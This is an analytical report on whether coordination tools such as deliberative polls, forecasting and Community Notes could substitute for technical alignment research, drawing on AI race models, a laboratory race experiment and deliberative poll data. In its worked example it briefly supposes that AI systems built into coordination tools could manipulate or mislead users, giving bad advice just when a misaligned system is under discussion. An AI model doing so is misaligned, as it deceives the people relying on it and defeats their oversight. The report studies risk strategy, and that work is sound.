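# Can Better Human Coordination Tools Substitute for Technical Alignment Work?

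## The claim and the terms it uses

Technical alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. A coordination tool is a method or piece of software that helps people form judgements, reach decisions or work together. Both attract people who fear that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. These people have limited money and staff to spend on preventing one, and some of them now argue that coordination tools would do more good than alignment research. They think developers and governments could avoid the worst outcomes if they saw the dangers in time and acted on them together.

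### What the two kinds of work look like

The most familiar alignment technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard step in building chatbots. Dung and Mai (2025) explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that a language model trained only to predict text tends to behave erratically and follow instructions badly. So developers ask people to judge the model's outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and then adjust the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the raters consistently reward harmless answers, the model becomes more likely to give them. In a variant, an AI system does some or all of the judging, following a written list of principles called a constitution.

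The technique depends on raters recognising good work and on the reward model capturing what they prefer. Either can fail, especially when a system does work that people can't easily check, and much alignment research addresses that situation. In one proposal, known as debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood.

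Coordination tools are more varied. The best-known design for deliberation is the deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive a balanced briefing, discuss the issue in moderated small groups and question experts. In AI-assisted deliberation, a language model helps by summarising, mediating or facilitating. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that promotes such tools, describes a version called "fast facilitation", software that would quickly show where a group agrees and disagrees and help it reach a decision everyone can live with.

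In a forecasting tournament, people or machines give probabilities for future events, and organisers score them on accuracy. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. Forethought sketches a newer format, a service that would answer typed questions much as a search engine does, but with probabilities as good as those of a superforecaster, someone with a strong record of past predictions.

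Community Notes, on the social network X, is a working example of collaborative software. Users write and rate short notes that add context to misleading posts. Forethought would like something similar for all online content. The algorithm behind Community Notes is fairly simple, and a coordination tool doesn't have to involve AI.

These tools are separate from the agreements they might support. Many advocates ultimately hope for a common rule that limits the speed of AI development and binds every developer at once. A tool might help people negotiate such a rule or verify that everyone is keeping it, but it can work as designed without anyone adopting a rule. Governments can also sign a treaty without any new software.

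### Who makes the claim

Douglas (2025), in *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, comes closest to stating the claim outright. Douglas argues that almost nobody wants the world to end, so if people end it anyway, it will be because they were bad at collective action, at steering institutions or at working out what is true. There should therefore be some level of competence, perhaps a very high one, beyond which humanity could largely eliminate the risks it creates for itself. Douglas adds that AI will make new kinds of coordination possible as it becomes more dangerous, and so wants a massive increase in collective reasoning and coordination to be a core strategy, "potentially as an even higher priority than technical alignment".

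The word "potentially" is important in that sentence. Douglas was asking for a serious effort to map out what such a society would look like and whether it is feasible, not claiming that it is. The first step of the argument is also imprecise. One reader replied that people might destroy themselves because they failed to understand some important fact in time, and Douglas conceded that the word "epistemics" was being used to cover many things. The objection matters for the comparison because much of what alignment research produces is facts about how AI systems behave.

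People discussing the claim often mention a figure from Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), which proposes that "perhaps around 30%" of people in the existential-risk field should already be focusing on accelerating useful AI applications. Besides coordination applications such as automated negotiation and treaty verification, this category includes epistemic applications such as forecasting and fact-checking, and applications aimed at particular risks, such as automated alignment research. Someone who spends the year curating datasets so that AI systems can do alignment research therefore counts towards the 30%. Forethought does not break the figure down, so the 30% can't support any particular share for coordination tools alone.

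The careers organisation 80,000 Hours defines the category more narrowly and asks for less. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, Qureshi excludes tools for aligning models and suggests that a few hundred thoughtful, entrepreneurial people should work on the rest. Qureshi adds that readers might do even more good in one of the organisation's top-priority areas, and that Forethought is more optimistic. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* made a bolder claim, offering stipends for work that "could be decisive in averting existential risk", but this comes from a recruitment notice, which is unlikely to be carefully hedged.

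### Three readings of "substitute"

Economists call two inputs substitutes if having more of one lowers the value of adding the other, and complements if it raises that value. People in this debate use "substitute" more loosely, to make at least three different claims.

The most ambitious version of the claim is full replacement, meaning that with good enough coordination, nobody needs to solve alignment. Douglas writes that in the limit the strategy would let humanity "sidestep the alignment problem for as long as necessary", presumably because a well-coordinated world would not build systems it could not control. When readers pressed the point, Douglas made a much weaker claim, that the approach is very hard but "not obviously harder" than aligning powerful AI, and "likely complementary" to it.

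*Paths and waystations in AI safety*, by Joe Carlsmith, separates safety progress (the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely) from risk evaluation (tracking and forecasting the danger) and capability restraint (steering or holding back development when safety requires it). Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on these questions in a personal capacity, compares AI development to an expedition into a cave coated with toxic slime. Safety progress is a heat-lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and restraint is the ability not to step forward until the way is clear. Coordination tools mostly improve risk evaluation and restraint. Without the lamp, the expedition can stop or look for a way around the slime, but it can't clear the passage.

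Whether halting is good enough depends on how long it can last. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith doubts that restraint would hold indefinitely in practice, and so expects that someone will eventually have to use the time it provides for technical work. Carlsmith supports significant effort on restraint but rejects the idea that the field should effectively give up on technical progress.

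The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long done alignment research, moved some way in that direction. According to MIRI (2024), it reoriented in 2023 towards policy and public communication, aiming for an international halt to progress toward smarter-than-human AI, and kept research as a third objective. This is not much of a precedent for replacing alignment research with tools, because MIRI is seeking an agreement, and the halt would last only until humanity's understanding had changed drastically.

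A more modest claim concerns marginal value, the improvement that one more dollar or researcher would bring, rather than the value of a whole field. Alignment research could be indispensable and still benefit less from one more person than a neglected area would. Forethought argues roughly this way. It expects work on useful applications to be "higher leverage" than direct technical work in many cases, because such work could direct far more cognitive labour and few people have explored it. On this reading, a low chance of success does not settle the matter. As Carlsmith points out in a note about restraint, the case for extra effort depends on how far it shifts the probability of success, how much that shift is worth, and what the same effort would achieve elsewhere.

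Coordination tools could also serve as insurance. Carlsmith uses "building the brakes" to mean giving humanity the option to restrain AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. Someone could think alignment research is the better investment on average and still want brakes, since they would matter most in the cases where the research had fallen short, although they would have to work in exactly those cases.

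### From a better tool to a safer outcome

On any of these readings, a tool reduces the risk from AI only if four things happen in turn:

1. The tool improves people's judgement.
2. The improved judgement reaches someone with power over a decision, who uses it.
3. The resulting decision changes AI development.
4. That change lowers the risk.

The whole chain can be unlikely to hold even when each step is likely to. If each of the four steps had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold about 24% of the time. The 70% figure is only illustrative, but the calculation explains why a well-run experiment showing that a tool improves judgement is only the beginning of a case for substitution.

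The step from judgement to decision is the problem of uptake, which is whether the people with power over a decision use what a tool produces. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay by someone whom decision-makers pay to think about the future, argues that more, faster and more accurate forecasts will not by themselves be useful to the people who decide. Advocates do not really dispute this. Douglas lists adoption as a possible obstacle, above all for international coordination and democratic oversight, and Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that building useful systems will eventually stop being the hard part.

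A decision-maker who accepts the advice may still be unable to change much. If one cautious company slows down, for example, its competitors can carry on. Carlsmith is much more hopeful about regulation within a single country than about restraint between countries, where no body has the authority of a national government. Carlsmith also notes that if political will is the main obstacle to a global pause, it is unclear how much AI labour would help.

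Better coordination may not lower risk, because it also helps people with bad aims. Forethought warns that some tools could help small cliques gain and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could set off a race to extort rivals with credible threats. *AI for human reasoning for rationalists*, written by a supporter of the approach, calls collusion the dark side of coordination and asks builders to consider how a tool could backfire before they choose a project or decide how to distribute it.

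Timing matters to all four steps. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes one possible path where AI has little effect on the world until a sudden burst of self-accelerating progress produces extremely advanced systems. Institutions are then still much like today's, and preparing to automate safety research looks especially important. On another path, AI first changes how people find information, decide and coordinate, and plans that need ambitious cooperation become more realistic. Forethought thinks people may be able to influence the order. Douglas accepts that the strategy fails if progress is really fast.

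Alignment research also depends on a chain of steps. A technique must work, and developers must then adopt it even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Dung and Mai call that disadvantage, often a loss of performance, a safety tax, and they count unwillingness or inability to bear it among the general ways in which safety techniques fail. A coordination tool that helped competing developers accept the tax together would make alignment research more valuable, so the two would be complements in the economist's sense.

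### A worked example

Suppose a catastrophe requires someone to build a misaligned system, which has probability 0.5, and someone to deploy it, which has probability 0.6. The risk is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Alignment research that lowers the first probability by 0.1 reduces the risk to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, while coordination that lowers the second by 0.1 reduces it to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Alignment research comes out slightly ahead, but only because the two cuts are the same size. If the money that buys a cut of 0.1 in the probability of misalignment could buy a cut of more than 0.12 in the probability of deployment, coordination would be the better purchase. Equal proportional cuts to either probability reduce the risk equally, so halving either one leaves a risk of 0.15. *Defense in depth*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives this as the general rule for threats that multiply.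 Nobody knows how far a dollar moves each probability, and arguing about which problem is bigger cannot settle where the next dollar should go without that information.

In this example, coordination and alignment work are substitutes, because once coordination has lowered the chance of deployment to 0.5, the same alignment work removes 0.05 of risk instead of 0.06. If either the chance of deployment or the chance of misalignment fell to zero, work on the other would no longer reduce this risk. Only in that extreme case does one input fully replace the other. But if slower deployment also gives alignment researchers more time, enough for the same team to cut the chance of misalignment by 0.2 instead of 0.1, their work removes 0.10 of risk. That is more than it removed before anyone coordinated, so the inputs are now complements.

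All this arithmetic assumes that a system is equally likely to be deployed whether or not it is misaligned, which is doubtful. Developers who notice a problem may hold the system back, which would make the risk lower than 0.30. The risk with coordination tools could also be higher than calculated, because many of the proposed tools contain language models, and Forethought itself warns that AI systems built into people's platforms and decisions could manipulate or mislead them. If a tool gives bad advice in just those cases where the system under discussion is misaligned, the chance that a misaligned system is deployed stays at 0.6, so the risk stays at 0.30 and coordination does not reduce it.

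Dung and Mai show how much this can matter with two extremes. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in ten billion if their failures are independent, and one time in ten if their failures always coincide. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, models a case closer to this one, with four layers of protection: technical barriers to very powerful AI, a ban on the research, alignment, and human oversight. If each layer has an even chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of disaster is 6.25%. But some methods of oversight rely on aligned AI, so they are unavailable when alignment has failed. Allowing for that raises the figure to about 9.4%, and allowing for methods that rely on a ban raises it to about 10.4%.

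Grossi adds that a failed attempt at a ban might do harm, because research funding would dry up while AI advanced anyway, and people would understand the resulting systems less well than if they had kept working on them. For anyone who wants coordination tools as insurance, the main worry is that the tools could fail along with the AI systems whose risks are in question. This is a reason to keep some tools that do not depend on those systems, such as deliberative polls with human moderators.

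## What models of an AI race say about coordination and safety research

Developers react to their rivals and to changes in risk, which the example of the two probabilities left out. A company that learns its rival is close behind may hurry, and a company whose models have become safer may decide that it can risk going faster. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of these reactions, which allow a more exact answer to whether coordination and safety research are substitutes. The answer depends on untested assumptions, and many of the numbers are guesses.

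### Racing by cutting corners

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. For example, a careful team with capability 1.5 and safety level 0.8 scores 0.7, so it loses to a weaker team with capability 1.2 and safety level 0.4, which scores 0.8. The chance of disaster is then 60%.

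How much a team will risk depends on its enmity towards the others. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. A team with enmity 0 therefore doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. Teams might reach one by cutting their precautions little by little in response to each other, until the added risk of another cut would outweigh the better chance of winning.

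Surprisingly, disaster can become more likely when teams know more about capabilities. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, they all choose the same safety level. If each team knows only its own, weak teams take risks and strong teams are careful. If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, because a leader with a small lead has to sacrifice safety to stay ahead. For two teams with enmity 1 and μ = 2, the formulas in the paper give a disaster probability of zero with no information, 33% when teams know only their own capability, and 42% when capabilities are public.

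Public information does worse here because close races are more common than races in which every team is weak. When capabilities are private, the winner is dangerous only if it, and therefore every other team, is weak, whereas with public capabilities the winner is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close, however strong they are. The ranking reverses when enmity and μ are both 0.5, where the same formulas give 78% for private information and 67% for public.

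Lower enmity reduces the risk whatever the teams know. Halving it in the first example lowers the 33% risk to 19% and the 42% risk to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They also note that secrecy can lower the risk within a race but make it harder for the teams to agree to stop racing.

### When it helps to know more

In that model the highest score always wins, so even a tiny lead decides the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Two states compete, and each one's chance of winning depends on its lead multiplied by *m*, which measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 points gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* = 1 and 95% when *m* = 6. At *m* = 6, a lead of only 0.1 points gives 65%.

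When luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting corners, and even closely matched rivals prefer to be careful. Public information may still reveal that states are close, but it can do more good than harm, because states that discover they are far apart compete less. Under secrecy, a laggard that doesn't know how far behind it is may take risks in the hope of winning. For the parameter values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, private information is more dangerous than public information when *m* is below about 6, and less dangerous above that.

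They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, apparently hoping that the United States would give up. Instead, the US Air Force concluded that it was far behind, and the country rushed to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible information about the true numbers might have prevented that race. By contrast, Sputnik showed the American government that a close rival had just moved ahead, and the government sped up its own satellite programme. The authors chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases can't also test it.

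The model's implications for AI depend on how decisive the race is now. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early on, when nobody knows what will work, and to rise as researchers become more certain. They say this happened with the atomic bomb between about 1940 and 1942. Their case for revealing capabilities is therefore strongest early in a race and could fail near the end, when advocates of coordination most want their tools to work. In a summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against updating too strongly on any single model, including their own.

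### What a transparency tool should reveal

In both models the information is about who is ahead, so the results don't show that transparency is good or bad in general. A public ranking, for example, could backfire if it showed two developers nearly tied late in a decisive race.

Warnings about danger can have a similar effect. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. Publishing a warning lets defenders prepare, but because advanced projects find such evidence more often, a rival may infer that the lab is ahead and speed up. The motivating case is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Ding notes that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed any competitor's schedule.

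In Ding's model, the labs with the most to lose from being chased keep quiet more often. Paying labs to report can produce more warnings and make each warning more likely to set off a chase. Adding a confidential channel can reduce the chasing that follows each public warning. Voluntary warnings still reduce the risk of a shared accident on balance if lowering that risk is a lab's only reward for speaking up, because the lab would stay silent if they didn't.

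The theory is more encouraging about tools that reveal whether rivals are keeping to an agreed pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that could each choose to advance their capabilities only as fast as safety advances. If each firm learns of the other's internal progress only after a delay, a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before the other responds. Over a middle range of danger, both firms will keep to the pace only if the delay is short enough, so faster monitoring could make restraint possible. If the danger is low enough, no amount of monitoring helps, because each firm would rather race whatever the other does.

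The theoretical case is therefore stronger for a tool that verifies restraint than for one that ranks competitors. Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. model races in which the competitors have no agreement, so their warnings do not apply directly to a tool that checks whether an agreement is being kept.

### Why racing labs refuse to slow down

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes both safety research and a common rule in one model and quantifies both. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a research share, the fraction of its computing power used to make models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. When the labs race, the research share is 50% and takeoff lasts 18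 months.

Meanwhile, each lab builds up safety knowledge. The safety yield is how much of this knowledge a month of safety research adds. At the baseline yield, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been.

Using a model of a given capability is dangerous for as long as the use lasts, and training a stronger one is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties. Gan adds these two dangers and scales the sum down by the knowledge accumulated so far. The result is the hazard, the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes if it hasn't already. Hazards add up over time, and a total of *H* gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−*H*). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year totals 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11%.

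Labs that slow down know more when they reach each capability level, but they also stay at each level longer. Gan defines the "value of a month" as the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay. In the baseline, this value is 8.3% at racing speed, meaning that a month's delay would lower total hazard by 0.083. The value shrinks as the labs slow down.

A lab accepts another month of delay only if the value of that month clears a hurdle. For a racing lab, the hurdle comes out as follows:

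1. Arriving a month earlier raises the lab's expected payoff by 0.25%, because money now is worth more than money later.
2. It also improves the lab's odds of winning commercial leadership, which is worth another 2.5%. That makes 2.75% in all.
3. The lab counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, because the three labs share the danger. So a month of delay has to remove three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before the lab finds it worthwhile.

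Under a common rule, all the labs arrive at the same time, so no lab's odds of winning change, and the whole hazard counts. The only part of the hurdle left is the 0.25% from discounting, which makes the hurdle under racing 33 times as high as the hurdle under a common rule.

Racing carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. The common rule that is best for the labs jointly lowers it to 6% by cutting the research share from 50% to 0.06% and lengthening takeoff from 18 months to 69. This would nearly halt capability research for almost six years. If the rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7% and the risk is 47%.

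One lab can't reduce the risk much alone. If a single lab adopts the 0.06% share, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This achieves 27% of the reduction the common rule would bring. A promise by all three labs to slow down wouldn't hold without enforcement, because each would gain by speeding up again. Gan concludes that the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, would not slow the race.

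Having fewer competitors would lower the risk. In Gan's baseline, the risk is 53% with two racing labs and 81% with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In that model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes disaster more likely. The paper finds that consolidation and commitment devices can improve welfare in some environments.

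Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace without any rule if each immediately published all its capability findings. There would then be no lead to race for. Each lab's research would also move every lab forward, so each would take into account all of the hazard it added. With public information in Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, teams learn how good their rivals are but cannot use what their rivals know.

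Gan says this is an ideal case. If labs publish late, some of the competition returns, and if they keep some research private, they again have a reason to speed up. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would get the findings too. We can therefore learn little from the result about how real open-source projects would affect the race.

### What better safety research achieves in a race

If alignment researchers raise the safety yield by a quarter, the labs raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls from 75% to 66%. It would have fallen to 63% if the labs had kept their share at 50%.

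A better yield has two opposite effects on the value of a month of delay. Each month removes a larger part of the remaining hazard, but there is less hazard left to remove. At racing speed the second effect is slightly stronger, so the value of a month drops below the 8.3% hurdle and the labs speed up until it reaches the hurdle again. Across the higher yields that Gan tabulates, this faster racing offsets between 26% and 34% of the safety gain from alignment research, so most of the gain remains.

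Forcing labs to do more safety work has a similar result. If all three must spend 25% of their computing power on safety, they put the other 75% into capability research and leave nothing for customers. The risk then falls to 53.6%, a larger drop than the better yield brings. But imposing the requirement on every lab takes coordination, so the drop can't be credited to alignment research alone.

The table uses Gan's risk figures to examine whether better safety research makes a common rule more or less valuable. Its last column is the difference between the two columns before it.

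| Safety yield, relative to baseline | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule | Points removed by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 89.1% | 7.4% | 81.7 |
| 1 | 75.0% | 5.8% | 69.2 |
| 1.25 | 66.1% | 4.9% | 61.2 |
| 1.5 | 59.1% | 4.3% | 54.8 |
| 2 | 44.0% | 3.5% | 40.5 |

As the yield rises, the rule removes fewer points of risk, so the rule and a higher yield are partial substitutes over this range. Likewise, raising the yield by a quarter lowers risk by 8.9 points in a race but only 0.9 points under a common rule, because so little risk is left. But the rule removes about 92% of the racing risk in every row, so the substitution is mostly the same kind as in the earlier example with two probabilities.

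If the safety yield is zero, labs learn nothing by waiting and are only exposed to danger for longer. Slowing down then has no value at any research share, and even a common rule would not slow anyone. A common rule is worth having only if there is some safety learning, so the two inputs are complements as the yield first rises from zero. They must become substitutes somewhere below three quarters of the baseline yield. Gan's figures don't show where, because at half the baseline the calculation found no equilibrium in which all three labs behave alike.

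### Whether safety research needs time

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a related argument without the mathematics. Much of safety research tries to find out whether a system is dangerous, through capability tests, alignment audits and forecasts. A developer that can't hold back gains little from learning that its next model is unsafe. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to work with the models at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them, so they will probably know less when each new level arrives. On this view, coordination that slows the race makes alignment research more productive.

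However, some people argue that alignment progress depends mainly on progress in frontier AI, because results from weak models may not carry over to strong ones and strong models may eventually do much of the alignment research themselves. If so, slowing AI development slows alignment research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge this argument, and their point about time at each level partly answers it. Even if researchers need the newest models, they will learn more from studying one for six months than for three.

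Gan's main numbers depend on this dispute, because the baseline assumes that a month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge however capable AI systems are. If most of the useful learning became possible only near the end of takeoff, early months of delay would be worth much less than Gan's model implies, and a common rule would work best if it imposed its delay later.

Coordination and safety research could also be complements because, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, good safety research may make restraint easier to agree on. In their model, whether firms race or keep pace with safety depends on how the danger of getting ahead of safety compares with two thresholds. Below the lower one, restraint cannot last. Above the upper one, universal racing stops being an equilibrium. Both thresholds fall as safety advances faster, because a firm that keeps pace with safety then gives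 up less growth. With the profit parameters from their illustrations, and the simplifying assumption that the danger is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1 when safety advances at half the maximum speed of capabilities. They fall to 0.1 and 0.2 when safety advances at nine tenths of that speed. Gan's model can't show this effect because it leaves out how a common rule comes about.

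Between the two thresholds, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, and both firms would be better off with restraint. But a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing just loses its lead. This is probably the most promising situation for coordination tools in these models. The firms don't need a regulator to force them to slow down, but each has to be confident that the other will too. A tool that helped them agree to slow down and check that both were doing so might be enough.

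### A break-even calculation

We can use Gan's figures to estimate how much a coordination tool would have to achieve to match a given advance in alignment research. The arithmetic below is this report's own.

In a race, raising the safety yield by a quarter cuts risk by 8.9 points, from 75.0 to 66.1, while a common rule cuts it by 69.2 points. If a rule would otherwise have no chance, coordination tools do as much good as the research when they raise that chance by about 13 percentage points (8.9 ÷ 69.2). A more modest rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months cuts risk by 28 points, from 75 to 47, so the tools would have to raise its chance by about 32 percentage points.

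The 13-point figure is favorable to the tools because it assumes they would help bring about a near-halt lasting years. Governments seem more likely to accept the rule with a limited delay, but under that rule the tools have to do more than twice as much.

The threshold also depends on how likely the full rule is without any tools. If that chance is 30%, the better yield saves only about 6.5 points on average, because it matters little if the rule is adopted. Tools then need to raise the chance of the rule by about 9 percentage points rather than 13. So someone who thinks an agreement is fairly likely anyway has more reason to work on tools, provided that the tools can still make one more likely.

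The better use of money again depends on costs that nobody knows. Someone who thinks alignment research is stuck might support coordination work even if it is unlikely to succeed, while someone who sees no route to an international agreement will consider even 9 points unrealistic.

The inputs are also illustrative judgements, as Gan says. The 75% risk and the 18-month takeoff come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of the commercial contest so that racing labs choose a 50% research share, so the fast race is an assumption and the strength of the contest is inferred from it. If takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces that research share. Gan also leaves losses to everyone else out of the labs' payoffs and assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does.

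Gan therefore reports a less alarming case, with a 25% risk when labs race. The racing hurdle is then 6.9 times the common rule's instead of 33 times, and the rule reduces the risk to 3.8%, a drop of about 21 points instead of 69. Gan doesn't say how much a higher yield would lower the risk in this case. If it removed the same proportion of the racing risk as before, about 12%, it would lower the risk by 3 points and the break-even would be 14 percentage points. The comparison between tools and research would hardly change, although both would matter much less. Even 25% may be too high, since Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%.

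### A race in the laboratory

All these models assume that developers calculate how to respond to their rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually behave, using participants recruited online and paired as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player who had gone further won a prize, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk of a setback increased with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

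The analysis covers 338 participants. The researchers had registered two hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate test of people's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. (The researchers added the 10% group later.)

They then explored what did predict unsafe play, and the clearest predictor was the rival's previous move. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence that falling behind predicts unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, those further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.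 Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

These results are exploratory, and the researchers caution that they don't establish cause and effect. A setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a disaster in the models hurts everybody. Still, if developers copy each other's corner-cutting, as these players seem to have done, preventing the first unsafe move could also prevent later ones. The experiment doesn't show that a coordination tool could prevent that first move. Unsafe play was common even though every player could see the rival's moves and progress. Fernández Domingos and Han list transparency, commitment, monitoring and coordinated slowdown among the interventions that future experiments should test.

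## Deliberative polls: controlled studies of people deciding together

The race models take each side's aims as given, but deliberation is meant to change people's minds by having them hear the case against their own view before they decide. The deliberative poll is a good first test of a coordination tool because organisers measure opinions before and after the discussion and usually compare participants with a control group.

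### How a deliberative poll works

As *DeliberationBench* (2026), a paper on how language models influence their users' views, recounts, the political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. Fishkin wanted to know what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and resources to consider it in depth. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, set out the procedure:

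1. Organisers recruit a random sample of the relevant public.
2. They survey the sample before anyone has seen any material.
3. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which an advisory committee of people with different views has checked for balance and accuracy.
4. Organisers assign participants at random to small groups. A moderator, trained to give no hint of a personal opinion, makes sure that the arguments on both sides come up.
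5. Each group agrees on questions and puts them to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
6. Participants answer the original survey again, in private.
7. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without the briefing or the discussions.

Unlike a citizens' assembly, a deliberative poll has no vote and no joint recommendation. Participants never have to tell the group their final position, so they have less reason to go along with the others.

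### America in One Room

In September 2019, Fishkin's team brought 526 registered voters from around the United States to Dallas for a long weekend, and all but three completed it. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited them and a control group of 844. Groups of about 13 people discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

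The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans started at opposite ends of the scale, and most other members of each party who had a view leaned the same way as those at their party's end. After the weekend, the parties had moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26, compared with the control group, counting a Pacific trade agreement on which the gap did not shrink significantly but Republicans crossed over to the Democrats' side. The table gives average ratings for seven of the polarised proposals.

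| Proposal | Republicans, before and after | Democrats, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.30 → 2.39 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protections for people brought to the US illegally as children | 4.64 → 6.11 | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 7.52 → 5.72 | 1.87 → 1.84 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Rejoin the Pacific trade agreement | 4.24 → 6.15 | 7.16 → 8.56 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
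| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 2.68 → 1.35 | 6.82 → 3.51 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Tax capital gains like wages | 4.61 → 4.58 | 6.35 → 6.49 | 1.74 → 1.91 |

Some of these shifts are very large for one weekend. Democratic support for the newborns' bond fell from 62% to 21%, and Republican support for the trade agreement rose from 23% to 62%. But in a simple average of the published figures for all 26 proposals, the gap between the parties fell from 3.9 points before the weekend to 3.0 after it, so about three quarters of it remained.

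The parties also sometimes moved closer without becoming more moderate. Democrats ended up further from the midpoint on refugees, and the parties converged on the newborns' bond because both turned against it. Participants moved to the left overall on four of the five topics and to the right on the economy, which makes it harder to attribute all the shifts to a political slant in the event.

People who started at 0 or 10 moved inwards on all 26 proposals. They could only move inwards, and some would have given a milder answer the second time even without deliberating. The control group is therefore essential, and the inward shifts were still significant on all 26 proposals after the researchers accounted for it.

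Participants also came to feel more warmly toward members of the other party. On a "feeling thermometer", where higher scores mean warmer feelings, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' average rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings barely changed.

### A year later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again after ten months, shortly before the November 2020 presidential election, and again afterwards. At ten months, participants' views on the polarised proposals had moved a long way back towards where they started. Deliberation had no lasting effect on their policy views compared with the control group.

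Just before the election, however, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. The researchers checked several explanations for this difference. Dropout from later surveys did not change how the two groups compared. Participants and controls who started with similar policy views judged the government's response to the pandemic similarly.

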